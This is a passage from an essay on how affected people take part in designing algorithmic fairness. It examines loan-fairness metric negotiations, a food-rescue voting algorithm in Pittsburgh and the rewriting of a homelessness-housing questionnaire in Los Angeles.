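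So all three teams compromised by combining metrics. Such a compromise lets most people keep something they want, but it is also easy to agree on when nobody has to build the result. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that the metrics can conflict, and ranking them by priority does not determine how much of the second metric a lender may give up to satisfy the first.

Team 3 put counterfactual fairness first, and this order matters because of how the tool tests it. The tool changes one characteristic in an applicant's record, such as gender, leaves everything else the same, and checks whether the decision changes. A lender can therefore get a perfect score by deleting age, gender and foreign-worker status from its data, even if job and savings carry much of the same information. P2, in another team, had noticed during her individual session that switching these characteristics made little difference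 because the model gave them almost no weight. An adviser working for the applicants could have explained this weakness to all three teams in a few minutes.

### What the private lists reveal

Everyone had first ranked the metrics alone, so each person's choices can be compared with what their team agreed on. Of the 17 people who attended a team session, 16 had at least one metric from their own list in the final agreement. The exception was P12, in Team 1. Her team adopted neither the metrics she had listed (consistency, the outcome test and equal opportunity) nor her preference for comparing single groups.

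She may have changed her mind, since counterfactual fairness also protects individuals, and P11 had argued that consistency, which compares each applicant with the five most similar ones, was too hard to explain to others. She may also have grown tired of being outvoted. P17's case is stranger, because she proposed the metric she had criticised in private. Perhaps she thought that adding the individual metrics fixed the flaw, or wanted to end the deadlock. Luo and colleagues do not report whether she repeated her objection to the team.

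The lists also suggest that discussion favours ideas that are easy to explain. With three points for a first choice, two for a second and one for a third, consistency scores 23 and counterfactual fairness 21. But all three teams adopted counterfactual fairness, and only Team 2 adopted consistency.

A private ranking could protect weaker members in three ways. It makes them work out what they want before a confident speaker tells them. It also lets a facilitator say that two people wrote down a different answer and ask the group to discuss it, without naming anybody. And people are more likely to keep an opinion they have committed to. In *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (1955), the psychologists Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard had students compare the lengths of lines after learning of other people's wrong answers. Students who had first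 written down their own answer went along with the wrong answers much less often.

EARN Fairness does not test whether this works for fairness metrics. Every participant had a private session, so there was no comparison team without one. Participants also did not rank the metrics privately again afterwards, although doing so would have taken only minutes and would have shown whether P12 was persuaded or just outvoted.

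Commitment may also make people inflexible. In Team 2, people who had already settled on their favourites defended them aloud and then could not give them up. Commitment probably helps both shy and stubborn applicants hold their positions. Luo and colleagues suggest that future tools should show the team everyone's preferences, but leave open whether to attach names. Applicants would have good reason to want their names left off when a credit manager is in the meeting.

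The teams consisted of lay people, mostly in their twenties, with no credit managers or developers, and nobody's loan depended on the result. The study therefore shows how near-equals negotiate. A bank's representative could have ended Team 1's tie by saying that one of the two metrics would be too expensive to calculate, and the team could not have checked the claim. Even among near-equals, a few people dominated one of the three discussions, and differences of rank would probably make that worse. The researchers had also chosen the eight metrics and the three protected characteristics, so the teams negotiated over options that others had set.

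### When the majority is biased

In September 2025 the same group released a follow-up with a looser agenda, *I think this is fair* (Luo, Nakao and colleagues, 2026). Each participant worked alone with a researcher for nearly two hours, chose which of the 20 facts about applicants mattered for fairness, and matched each with a metric or a custom definition. The 26 people in the analysis chose six facts on average. Fifteen of them included whether the applicant had a telephone, which no discrimination law mentions. Again, nobody chose demographic parity. Participants also tolerated less unfairness than experts usually do. They mostly accepted only deviations below 6%, while common standards allow 10% or 20%.

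The researchers excluded four other participants, who had judged fairness by whether the model used the right information to assess a person's ability to repay. That was reasonable for a study of outcomes, but in a real consultation, excluding people who understand the question differently would be a use of agenda power.

A developer would still have to build one system from these different wishes. The simplest way is to adopt the most popular choices, but Luo and colleagues warn that this offers no protection if society's values are biased. Suppose the lender consults ten people who mirror its customers, and one of them is the seasonal worker with the late winter payments. The other nine get a monthly salary and regard late payment as unreliable. Everyone votes honestly and nobody bullies her, but the majority chooses conditional statistical parity, with payment record as the condition.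 The lender then compares the seasonal worker only with other late payers, so the metric shows no problem.

A unanimity rule would give her a veto, but P12 had one too and got nothing from her list. If people do use their vetoes, the group risks what Luo and colleagues call "negotiation deadlock". They add that negotiation does not remove systemic bias and is hard to run with many people. A third option is to use mathematical optimisation to satisfy everybody at once. Luo and colleagues consider those methods immature, and with tolerances below 6% and conflicting metrics, there may often be no solution.

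Private ballots do not remove prejudice, and they may give full weight to some prejudices that open discussion would hold back. In a laboratory experiment, the political scientist David Hendry recorded people's attitudes to equality in private, then confronted them with a group that seemed to disagree. People who had expressed inegalitarian views were more likely to give way, although they did not necessarily change their minds.

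One safeguard is a minimum standard that no majority can vote away, such as the demographic parity that Curto and Comim require. However, participants in EARN Fairness did not much like this metric, even though 16 of the 18 were foreign nationals, so some of those who passed over it belonged to a group it could help. Having members of an affected group present therefore does not guarantee that they will protect that group's interests. In Team 3, four of the five members were foreign nationals, but the team agreed that the comparison of groups must include at least age and gender and did not insist on foreign-worker status.

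*Empowering Affected Individuals to Shape AI Fairness Assessments* (Luo, Ghanta and colleagues, 2026) asked each of 18 participants what fairness meant to them before showing them any metrics. The participants produced 47 criteria, only 15 of which used an existing metric unchanged. Another 18 concerned the model's reasoning, for example that it must not use gender or must give credit history the most weight. The list in EARN Fairness had no criteria of this kind. One participant wanted to protect people over 65 as well as those under 25, whereas experts working on credit usually protect only the young. Three people independently arrived at a measure that experts already use, the share of good applicants whom the model wrongly rejects.

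When the software could not express an idea, a researcher helped the participant make it precise and programmed it on the spot. An independent adviser could do the same for an affected group. But the participants worked separately, so the study does not show whether criteria this personal would survive negotiation.

### MAMMOth: negotiating between disciplines

The EU-funded project MAMMOth started instead with groups that AI systems often disadvantage. Its consortium included computer scientists, social scientists and organisations representing these groups, according to the EU research database CORDIS. *Negotiating AI fairness* (Gibin, Krasanakis and Grumodas, 2025) compares what these groups and the experts wanted.

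Gibin and colleagues interviewed 29 experts, including 17 social scientists and 10 computer scientists. They also ran six workshops, with 59 places filled in total, and a survey with 171 complete responses, which they do not claim was representative. The partner organisations recruited the lay participants, who included migrants, women at risk of social exclusion, unemployed people and LGBTQI+ researchers. The workshops opened with a short training session that included real cases of discrimination by AI, which may have influenced the concerns people raised afterwards.

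Both kinds of expert agreed that fairness depends on context and that stakeholders should take part, but they disagreed on whether a formula can capture fairness. For a computer scientist, "bias" usually means an imbalance in data that skews predictions and should be corrected. A sociologist asks which inequalities produced the data, and may conclude that an unbiased system still serves an unfair purpose. The lay participants wanted a human to make the final decision, with room for personal circumstances. No group of experts had raised the need for this flexibility. One interviewee had found the same split in workshops about lending, where lenders wanted AI to be systematic and clients wanted it to be compassionate.

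Gibin and colleagues conclude that fairness needs two negotiations, one between computer and social scientists and one between experts and lay people. For the first they propose a shared vocabulary, joint education, and "uncomfortable conversations" in which each side admits what it does not know. For the second they describe a procedure:

1. Computer scientists select the metrics that could apply and split them into simpler parts.
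2. Social scientists negotiate with them over how to turn those parts into options without mathematics.
3. Stakeholders rank the options.
4. The ranking determines which metric the developers treat as the main concern.

This would take some power over definitions away from computer scientists, who could no longer choose a formula alone and present it as a technical matter. But some of that power would go to sociologists rather than to migrants or loan applicants. Social scientists would influence the wording of the options, and Gibin and colleagues also want sociology to help educate lay people about the structures behind injustice. That education could help an applicant recognise an injustice she had taken for bad luck, but it could also lead her to adopt the teacher's view of what she ought to want. Computer scientists would also keep a good deal of agenda power, because they make the first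 selection.

The project tried part of this by asking 48 stakeholders which of four quantities a system should equalise between groups: the share of people it approves (demographic parity), the share of suitable people it approves, the share of unsuitable people it refuses, or its accuracy. For lending, the share of suitable people approved came out clearly ahead, so the researchers made something close to equal opportunity the main concern. For identity checks, three of the options did about equally well. Demographic parity did worse than the leading options in both cases.

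In EARN Fairness, only one person in 18 had put equal opportunity first. The two studies differed in their participants, their explanations and the metrics they offered. MAMMOth's participants chose from four options, which did not include the three most popular metrics in EARN Fairness or flexibility, the wish that set the lay participants apart from the experts. Gibin and colleagues recognise that individual circumstances are hard to measure, and suggest checklists or trained people who can interpret a system's predictions.

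In her conference talk, Gibin said the project had negotiated fairness both between disciplines and in turning vulnerable groups' concerns into technical requirements. "Negotiated" seems too strong a word for what the lay participants did in the published trial. They ranked options that experts had prepared, and the researchers averaged the rankings. A stakeholder in the minority had no chance to persuade the others, the way P10 did in Team 3, or to hold out for an addition, the way P15 did in Team 2. The participants also had no lender to bargain with, and Gibin and colleagues do not report that any lender adopted the result.

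## Sharing out donated food in Pittsburgh: the weight of each vote

The teams in EARN Fairness had to talk until they agreed, which helped confident speakers. Counting votes avoids the need for this discussion, and *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) tried it with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that collects surplus food from donors such as grocery shops. An employee called a dispatcher chooses a recipient organisation, such as a food pantry or shelter, and a volunteer drives the food there.

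On a busy day each dispatcher had more than 100 donations to place, and often picked whichever organisation came to mind. As a result, 20% of the recipient organisations received 70% of the donations. The charity's manager had earlier said that she might favour a place because its staff answered the phone, or "because a kid smiled at me the last time I was there" (Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, 2017).

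The charity wanted an algorithm that would suggest recipients, so that dispatchers would save time and the food would be spread more evenly. But donors are often in wealthier areas, so keeping volunteers' drives short can mean less food for poor neighbourhoods. Lee and colleagues asked the people involved to settle this trade-off.

### A model for each participant

The 23 participants were three employees of the charity, eight people from recipient organisations, six volunteers and six people from donor organisations. Each built a model of their own judgement, in up to three sessions:

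1. The participant saw 40 to 50 random pairs of imaginary recipients and chose which should get a donation. Software then trained a model on the answers.
2. The participant wrote explicit rules, giving points for each factor, such as a high poverty rate or a short drive.
3. The participant compared the two models, without being told which was which, and chose the one that should vote for them.

The trained model gives each recipient a score. If $x$ lists a recipient's characteristics and $\beta_i$ lists how much person $i$ cares about each of them, the score is $\beta_i \cdot x$. People answer inconsistently, so the model adds random noise to the scores, and the chance that person $i$ prefers recipient $x$ to recipient $y$ is

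$$P(x \succ_i y) = \Phi\big(\beta_i \cdot (x - y)\big)$$

Here $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The chance is 50% if the scores are equal and 84% if $x$ scores one point more. The software looks for the $\beta_i$ that makes the person's actual answers most likely.

Ten of the 15 people who finished all the sessions chose the trained model. On 50 new pairs, each person's trained model matched between 56% and 94% of that person's answers. One pantry director preferred his own rules, although they matched only 76% of his answers and the trained model matched 90%. He thought a policy should come from principles rather than case-by-case choices.

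The method also affected what people asked for. One employee wrote rules that favoured poor neighbourhoods. But when she compared pairs, she thought about the day's driving, and the model trained on her choices favoured short trips. She chose the trained model because she found it more realistic.

Eight people, none of them from the employee group, left early because their schedules or jobs changed. The system still counted their models' votes. Three of the eight came from recipient organisations and had never reviewed their models.

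The researchers also kept some power over the agenda. They chose the eight factors from the earlier interviews, taking the ones people mentioned most often that also had reliable data. How fast an organisation can hand out food mattered to some participants, but it is not among the eight.

### Adding up the rankings

When a donation arrives, every model ranks all the possible recipients. The Borda rule combines these rankings by assigning points. With three recipients, each model's first choice gets two points, its second gets one and its last gets none. The recipient with the most points wins.

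Suppose eight voters rank pantry A over B over C, and two voters from recipient organisations rank C over B over A. By headcount, A gets 16 points, B gets 10 and C gets 4. Now suppose the recipient organisations as a group hold a share $w$ of the vote, whatever their number, and the total vote is 1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recipients hold a share $w$ | $2(1-w)$ | 1 | $2w$ |
| $w$ = 20% (headcount) | 1.6 | 1 | 0.4 |
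| $w$ = 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $w$ = 60% | 0.8 | 1 | 1.2 |

The order reverses once $w$ passes one half. Nobody has changed their mind, and nobody has spoken.

This removes some of the advantages that status gives in a meeting. A dispatcher can't interrupt a pantry worker, and the worker's model votes on every donation even if she would never speak up in front of the staff. But she also can't persuade anyone. If the two recipients know that pantry A throws away half its bread, their models can rank it last, but the other eight voters don't learn the reason.

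Under the Borda rule, an option that most voters rank first can still lose. Suppose six voters rank A over B over C and four rank B over C over A. B wins with 14 points to A's 12. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) describes the rule as favouring broad acceptability over deep support, and shows that a common way of training language models on people's preferences approximates it. The result can also depend on which options are listed. Without C, A beats B by six votes to four, so whoever decides which pantries are eligible can change the winner.

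### Forty-six votes for the staff

Lee and colleagues asked participants how much each group's vote should count, some of them in a workshop and the others in interviews. All but one thought that it should depend on the group's role. The researchers averaged the answers and divided each group's votes equally among its members:

| Group | People | Share of people | Share of votes | Votes per person, out of 100 |
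|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charity's staff | 3 | 13% | 46% | 15.3 |
| Recipient organisations | 8 | 35% | 24% | 3.0 |
| Volunteers | 6 | 26% | 19% | 3.2 |
| Donors | 6 | 26% | 11% | 1.8 |

Participants gave the staff the most voting weight because the staff run the service and know the whole system. Everyone, including the donors themselves, gave donors the least because they have no part in the process after they hand over the food. Participants gave weight to recipient organisations because they have to accept the food, and to volunteers because they deal with both donors and recipients.

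So the weighting reduced the recipient organisations' share from 35% to 24% and gave each employee about five times as many votes as each person from a pantry. The employee who chose the more realistic of her two models had more votes than all six donors combined.

A group's share of the vote can also be a poor measure of its influence. Suppose each group votes as a bloc on which of two pantries should get a donation. The staff win with the support of any one other group, even the donors (46 + 11 = 57), and lose only if the other three unite against them (24 + 19 + 11 = 54). The recipient organisations win only with the support of the staff or of both other groups, and the same is true of the donors. The recipient organisations' 24 votes would therefore give them no more influence than the donors' 11. Real groups are less united than this, and with hundreds of possible recipients the Borda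 rule also counts how far apart two of them are in each ranking, so the extra votes probably add some influence. But the participants who proposed 24% probably did not have this in mind.

The staff's greater knowledge of logistics is a weak reason to give their votes more weight, because the models already use travel times as data. How much farther volunteers should drive to reach a poorer neighbourhood is a value judgement, and running the service gives nobody special insight into that. A better reason is that the staff would have to find volunteers for the longer drives, and the service could fail if the algorithm didn't account for this. That justifies giving the staff a substantial share of the vote, but it hardly justifies giving three people nearly half.

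The weight of each group's vote mattered because the groups disagreed. The staff cared much more about travel time and the date of the last donation than about anything else, whereas the other groups gave most factors roughly equal importance. One volunteer trusted the charity less after seeing that the staff gave little importance to poverty and food access. She could see this only because the researchers had shown everyone the average model of each group. In an ordinary meeting, the staff's priorities might have prevailed without anyone being able to tell how much they had influenced the decision.

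The comparison also led one employee to doubt the staff's assumption that volunteers cared mainly about short drives. After seeing the volunteers' models, she suspected that she had been hearing only from the people who complained.

Participants generally liked the Borda rule, and some called it democratic, but three found it hard to think of an alternative. An independent adviser could have shown them one and worked through the bloc example before they settled on the weights.

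### More even, and no farther to drive

Lee and colleagues tested the finished algorithm on 1,760 donations that the charity had handled over five months in 2018. They compared its choices with those the dispatchers had actually made:

| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Donations per recipient organisation (median) | 2 | 4 |
| Most donations to one organisation | 59 | 20 |
| Share of donations going to the less-served half | about 5% | about 20% |
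| Gini index (0 = equal, 100 = one organisation gets everything) | 68 | 42 |
| Poverty rate in the recipient's area (median) | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Distance per donation (median) | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

The algorithm spread the food more evenly, sent more of it to poorer areas, and slightly shortened the typical drive. The dispatchers had been relying more on memory than on trading equity for efficiency, and memory served neither goal, so the algorithm could improve both.

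However, the distances come from a simulation in which the chosen organisation always accepts the food and a volunteer always turns up. The researchers excluded organisations that were closed or could not take that kind of food, but dispatchers face other obstacles. In the 2017 interviews, for example, one volunteer told Lee, Kim and Lizarondo that she avoided some parts of the city when her son was with her.

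The Gini index is also calculated across organisations, not people. One participant's organisation served 20 people a month and another's served 500. A donation is a carload of about 60 meals, so if each organisation received four donations, the small one would have 12 meals per person and the large one about half a meal. Participants disagreed about whether to favour large or small organisations, and an even distribution between organisations does not resolve that disagreement.

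It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from participation. Lee and colleagues compared the algorithm with the dispatchers and with random choice, but not with an algorithm that the staff or the researchers had written alone. Random choice spread donations more evenly than the algorithm did, with a Gini index of 32, and almost any program that kept track of every organisation would have spread them more evenly than the dispatchers. The shift towards poorer areas is better evidence that the votes had an effect, since both the dispatchers and random choice roughly followed the pattern of poverty among the recipients.

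### The people who eat the food

None of the 23 participants took part as a client of a food pantry. The staff of recipient organisations were supposed to represent the clients' interests. Lee and colleagues give three reasons:

- Clients generally don't know how the food reaches them, so they lack the experience to judge how a decision affects donors, drivers and others.
- Staff at recipient organisations know the people they serve.
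- The charity had no contact details for clients, for privacy reasons, and some clients lack regular access to email or a phone.

The first reason is weak because the task was to choose between two recipients described by factors such as poverty and distance, and a page explained each factor. Donors also know little about what happens to the food after it leaves them, but this was treated as a reason to give them fewer votes rather than none. Clients know other things, such as whether the food was still good and how often a pantry runs out.

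The practical difficulty was real, but the same lead author had already worked around it. In 2017, with the director's permission, Lee, Kim and Lizarondo interviewed five pantry clients who were waiting their turn. Those interviews took about 15 minutes and training a model took an hour, so the training would have had to be shortened or some of it done by appointment. The designers of a housing questionnaire in Los Angeles also recruited affected people directly.

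The 2017 interviews also cast doubt on the claim that staff can speak for clients. All five clients thought it fairest to give more to the organisations in greatest need. Most recipient staff agreed at first, but three of the five declined when the interviewers asked them to rank the signs of need. One staff member could not say whether ten years of hunger mattered more than ten weeks. Overall, this group leaned towards equal shares. Their reluctance to rank need may be wise, since they saw details that a poverty rate leaves out, but their view differed from the clients' on the question the algorithm had to answer. Staff also had their own interests, such as the work of arranging pick-ups.

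Five clients of one pantry are too few to show what clients in general want. The models from recipient organisations favoured poorer areas, so the result might have been much the same with clients included. But one of the five had suggested letting people vote on which factors should count as need, and two years later the researchers held a very similar vote that included no clients.

One participant was Asian and the rest were white. Lee and colleagues say that this reflects the volunteers and non-profit staff of Pittsburgh, and that it resulted from inviting people through the charity's mailing list and accepting those who replied. Neither reason makes the group representative of the people who depend on the food. Four of the five clients in the 2017 interviews were African American.

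A Black volunteer in those interviews objected to sending food to the nearest organisation, because her community lived far from the donors and would be "pushed out". In the final vote, the group that cared most about travel time held 46% of the votes, and nobody with her experience of that neighbourhood had a vote. The researchers measured the algorithm's effect on poverty, income and access to food, but did not report its effect by race, so we cannot tell whether her community would have gained.

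Lee and colleagues acknowledged these gaps and planned to recruit clients and members of minorities for the next version. The weights would still matter with these new participants. If five clients joined the two recipients in the earlier example and agreed with them, A would still win by headcount, with 16 points to B's 15 and C's 14.

### What came afterwards

The researchers had built a working tool inside the charity's software. It showed a dispatcher the twelve highest-ranked organisations and how each group had ranked them, and the dispatcher made the final choice. The researchers planned to deploy the tool next, but there seems to be no published account of them doing so. *Social Choice and AI* (Procaccia, 2026), a lecture by one of the system's designers, still presents only the results on historical data.

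The charity's own platform, Food Rescue Hero, now suggests recipients too. In *People Over Algorithms*, Ridge, who works for the platform, explains that it bases its suggestions on several factors, including the time since an organisation's last donation, and leaves the decision to people. She does not mention votes by stakeholders. She reports that deliveries to the quarter of sites with the fewest have doubled since the feature began. This is the platform's own figure, with no comparison group, but it suggests that a simple reminder can achieve part of what the voting models did in the simulation.

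*RescueLens* (Raman, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports that since May 2025 the charity has also used a language model to sort volunteers' comments and identify donors and recipients that need attention. This gives volunteers, but not the people who eat the food, another way to influence the service.

Researchers call voting by models of this kind virtual democracy. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) lists kidney exchange and self-driving cars among its other proposed uses. Later research has mostly examined the effect on minorities. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, studied a simpler method that averages everyone's $\beta_i$ into one model. They represent each group's priorities as an arrow and measure disagreement by the angle between two arrows. In their model, a minority has less influence when it disagrees more with the majority. A minority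 with 30% of the population wins about 26% of disputes when the arrows are at right angles, but only about 13% when the angle is 150 degrees.

The Borda rule has a similar weakness. *The End Justifies the Mean* (Baharav, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) compared five ways of combining models, using the preferences of 19 of the food-rescue voters. These voters were similar enough that the method hardly mattered. With any of the five, the final ranking agreed with the worst-served voter on about 58% of pairs of recipients. That is far above the researchers' standard, a proportional share of 1 in 19, but a random ranking would be expected to agree on 50% of pairs.

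They then kept only the two factors on which the voters differed most, the date of the last donation and the total received. Under the Borda rule, agreement with the worst-served voter fell to about 9%. A proportional version, which reduces the weight of voters who have just got what they wanted, kept it at 30%. In a separate test with two sharply opposed groups, the Borda rule followed the majority's preferences almost entirely, as in the example with groups of eight and two voters.

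People might also vote dishonestly. In the example where B beat A by 14 points to 12, the six voters who prefer A could falsely rank B last, and A would win. Lee and colleagues consider this virtually impossible in their system, because each model votes on many unpredictable donations. But a pantry that serves 500 people could train its model always to favour large organisations, without predicting any donations. Feffer and colleagues note that replacing averages with the Borda rule does not necessarily solve the problem.

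A proportional ranking still has a limitation for food, because each donation goes only to the organisation ranked first. Proportionality would have to work across donations, so that a group that keeps losing eventually gets its choice. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) studies rules for such repeated decisions, which aim to give a group with a quarter of the votes its way about a quarter of the time. It tests the rules on models of how people in different countries think a self-driving car should act in an unavoidable crash, with the caveat that the results do not show such models are ready for use.

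## A housing questionnaire in Los Angeles: separate boards

The people who ate the donated food in Pittsburgh had no vote on where it went, but in Los Angeles, people who had been homeless had their own board, which met separately from the officials and funders. Between 2020 and 2023, its members helped researchers rewrite the questionnaire used to rank homeless people for housing.

### How 35 questions ranked people

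The questionnaire was the VI-SPDAT, short for Vulnerability Index – Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tool. Since 2012 the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required places that take its homelessness money to assess people in a standard way and help the most vulnerable first. In Los Angeles, a caseworker asked 35 questions about matters such as hospital visits, drug use and time in jail, and turned the answers into a score from 0 to 17. A score of 8 or more put a person in the queue for permanent supportive housing, which is a flat with services such as mental health care on site. People with higher scores were nearer the front (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025, *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*). Los Angeles County needs about four more of these flats for each one available (Stern, 2024, *LA thinks AI could help decide which homeless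 people get scarce housing*).

The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA) ran the system for the city and the county. Black people make up about 9% of the county's population and 30% of its homeless people. In 2018 LAHSA's committee on Black homelessness asked for research into whether the survey treated Black people fairly.

Researchers from the University of Southern California (USC) and UCLA tested how well the survey predicted harm, and published their results in the USC Center for AI in Society's *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (2023). They matched 71,747 surveys from 2015 to 2018 with county records from the following two years. They counted a person as harmed if the records showed an emergency or hospital visit, a psychiatric crisis, a jail booking or probation, a drug or alcohol diagnosis, or death. If you picked one person who came to harm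 and one who did not, there was a 54% chance that the first had the higher survey score, compared with 50% if scores were assigned at random.

To look for bias, the researchers turned each score into a predicted risk $p$. With $Y=1$ for people who did come to harm, they calculated the average risk that the survey missed:

$$\text{risk missed} = E[\,1-p \mid Y=1\,]$$

If the survey gives someone a 40% risk of harm and she ends up in hospital, its error is 60 percentage points. Among people who came to harm, the average error was 54 points for white people, about 57 for Latino people and about 60 for Black people. The survey had therefore rated white people as more vulnerable, on average, than Black and Latino people who also came to harm.

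The Markup, a news organisation that investigates technology, had already found in early 2023 that Black people got lower scores year after year. Those scores alone could have reflected lower risk, so the comparison with later harm is better evidence. It is still imperfect, because a jail booking also depends on whom the police choose to arrest.

Fear was probably part of the cause. Debra Jackson, who matches people with housing for a charity and sat on the community board, told Stern that Black clients in particular distrust the justice system. Many clients never learned how their answers would be used, so they had good reason to keep quiet about drugs or jail.

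### Two boards

| | Community Advisory Board | Core Planning Group |
|---|---|---|
| Members | 20 people, most of whom had been homeless | About 15 people from LAHSA, county health departments, funders, a research institute and the committee on Black homelessness |
| Meetings | Ten online meetings and seven working sessions | About four a year |
| Who ran it | A board member and a researcher, as co-chairs | The researchers, together with the funders |
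| Main task | Find faults in the survey, reword it and improve the interviews | Advise on policy and guide the research agenda |

In August 2020 the researchers sent applications for the community board to 57 people, whom they found through existing advisory groups of homeless people, service providers and nominations by other applicants. Of the 47 who applied, they chose 21, giving priority first to people who had experienced homelessness and then to members of marginalised groups. About a third of the board was Black and 14% was white. In contrast, the food charity in Pittsburgh invited people through its mailing list and ended up with an almost entirely white group.

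The board also included people who worked for homelessness services, not only people whom the survey had ranked. Of its members, 73% had been homeless and 59% worked for such services, so at least 32% had done both. One was Debra Gatlin, who lost her job in the 2008 recession, became homeless in her fifties, and later joined the county's mental health department, which also had a seat in the Core Planning Group. Someone like Gatlin has known the survey both as a homeless person and as a service worker, but a member who depends on a caseworker may hesitate to criticise caseworkers in front of several of them.

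The project paid clients $60 each to test the new survey, and paid most of the caseworkers who tested it $250. Its account of the community board doesn't mention paying members. If they were unpaid, attending 17 sessions would have been easiest for people whose employers counted attendance as work.

### Rewriting the survey

The first three meetings covered problems with the survey and with fairness in general. In June 2021 the board discussed which harm a new score should predict. The data scientists led this discussion and presented the outcomes they could find in county records, with the advantages and drawbacks of each. Carroll (2023), in *New report combines social work and artificial intelligence to address racial bias*, writes that similar answers kept coming up: without housing, vulnerable people end up in emergency rooms, in psychiatric holds or dead. The list of harms above came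 out of these talks and similar ones with the planning group. The members influenced which events counted as harm, but only from among those a county agency had recorded.

The researchers then trained a model to find the questions that best predicted those events, and nine were enough. Both boards objected that nine questions were too few and left out important subjects, so the researchers raised the number to 19. This was a real concession, but an easy one to make, because the ten extra questions hardly changed the score's accuracy or bias.

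Over the summer and autumn of 2021, members marked the questions they found invasive, insensitive or confusing. In November they wrote replacements, and the researchers collected the versions and had everyone vote online for the best. A member who said little in meetings could therefore still affect the wording. The votes in Pittsburgh had the same advantage, but in Los Angeles the members could also discuss the result. They tested the winning versions in mock interviews and kept revising until they and the researchers agreed.

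One question originally asked whether people took painkillers other than as prescribed, or sold them. The new version asks only about selling medication to get by, and includes an assurance that people won't be punished for answering "yes".

In spring 2022 the board worked on how caseworkers should ask the questions. Members who were caseworkers interviewed members who had been homeless, while the researchers watched. The board advised caseworkers not to do the survey at a first meeting, to find a private place, to ask whether the client is comfortable with the interviewer, and to offer a break after hard questions.

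Gatlin saw how much this matters in 2021, when she met a man who had taken the survey at least twice and scored 6. After she reassured him that nothing he said would get him into trouble, he told her things he had not told earlier interviewers, including that he had served in the military. His new score was 16, and he moved into a flat. A statistician with only the two scores could not have known that the difference came from the interview.

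Honesty matters even more under the new scoring. Clients get five points for having spent more than 24 hours in police detention in the past six months, and at most three for any other answer. Hiding a jail stay out of fear therefore loses a client more points than hiding any other answer.

Eighteen caseworkers tried the new survey with 36 clients. When the researchers shared the results, the boards asked for more Black, older and transgender clients, and the researchers added 13. Of the 49, 98% were comfortable with the process. Among the 30 who remembered the old survey, 55% thought the new one was better.

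| | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of ranking a person who came to harm above one who did not | 54% | 60% |
| Extra risk missed for Black people, compared with white people | 5.9 points | 0.7 points |
| Extra risk missed for Latino people, compared with white people | 3.2 points | 0.2 points |
| Share of the highest-scoring tenth who came to harm | 49% | 57% |

These improvements are impressive, especially the fall in bias, but they come from rescoring people's answers to the old survey. The trial of the new survey did not keep clients' answers, so it tested whether people liked the survey, not whether it predicted anything. The board changed the meaning of some questions and wanted its interview methods to change the answers. If they do, the points assigned to each answer may no longer be appropriate. The USC Center for AI in Society acknowledges that scores may rise even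 for people whose circumstances stay the same, and recommends regularly checking the results by race.

### Why meet separately?

Nancy Fraser doubted that people can set their status aside in discussion, and she valued separate forums for subordinate groups, which she called "subaltern counterpublics". Her main example was American feminism, with its own journals, bookshops and meetings. Women there developed terms such as "sexual harassment" for experiences that had lacked a name, and then brought them into general debate. For Fraser, a counterpublic both lets people withdraw and regroup and prepares them to argue with everyone else.

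Christopher Karpowitz, Chad Raphael and Allen Hammond applied a similar idea to organised forums in *Deliberative Democracy and Inequality* (2009). Organisers usually include disadvantaged people by giving them a proportional number of seats in a mixed group, where they may be outnumbered and outtalked. Karpowitz and colleagues argued for letting them also deliberate in an "enclave" of their own. In their case study, participants considered a range of opinions, learned about the subject, and persuaded outsiders to take their conclusions seriously. These results count against the common worry that like-minded people will push each other towards more extreme views. They give enclaves only "two cheers" in the subtitle, since a group still has to deal with the people it left out.

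The Los Angeles board did the first of Fraser's two jobs well. Its members could go through questions about sexual violence or selling medication without housing system officials listening, and they had nearly two years to get used to the subject and to each other. Gatlin told Stern that she felt heard.

For the second job they depended on the researchers, who presented results to each board and carried the reactions back. This protects members from being talked down but also makes them easier to ignore. An official can dismiss "the community had concerns" on a slide more easily than Gatlin describing the man whose score went from 6 to 16. A joint meeting, after the board had settled its position, would have given members a chance to question LAHSA directly and hear its reasons.

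### Which board prevailed?

The project's records show no open clash between the two boards. The records mostly combine the boards' feedback, so it is hard to tell which board asked for what, or whether one gave way.

The records show that LAHSA, a group of funders and a research institute held the agenda power. In the original call for proposals, they set the project's three goals: to improve the questions, the interviews and the use of the scores. They each had people in the Core Planning Group too. The community board joined after the goals were fixed. The affected group still had some say in starting the project, because the call was a response to the committee on Black homelessness, where the community board member Reba Stevens had been an influential voice.

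The planning group also steered the project towards the survey for single adults, who are the largest group. The community board spent four of its seven working sessions on the separate surveys for young people and families, but the project did not finish a new version of either. This choice had a serious drawback, because the Markup had found even wider racial gaps in the survey for people under 25.

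The researchers chose the measure of bias themselves. It compares the risk missed in each group, much like equal opportunity, but it looks only at people who came to harm instead of people who would repay a loan. That is a sensible choice when the main danger is overlooking someone in need, but it lowered accuracy. The model ranked people correctly 60% of the time, while a version built for accuracy alone would have done so 64% of the time. The researchers presented this trade-off to both boards.

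The sharpest recorded disagreement was within the community board. Stevens, who had been homeless on and off for 21 years, wanted the system to reach people early. She told Stern that she would have had a low score when she first lost her home at 19, and that help then might have spared her two decades of suffering. Eric Rice, who led the project, compared this to treating sprained ankles while other patients have arterial bleeds, though he admitted that the people with sprained ankles would eventually have arterial bleeds too.

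Both positions are reasonable, but HUD's rule gives priority to people with the most severe needs. The other board members sympathised with Stevens but concluded that they had to follow it. A HUD representative could not confirm to Stern whether an agency that broke the rule would lose money.

The rule seems to have been looser in practice than it sounded. Between 2016 and 2018, 14% of the people who got supportive housing had no survey score. By early 2024 LAHSA was also favouring people who had the documents needed to move in, a criterion that has little to do with vulnerability. An independent adviser, perhaps a housing lawyer working for the board, could have found out how much flexibility the rule allowed before the members gave up on Stevens's proposal.

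### Who gets the flat

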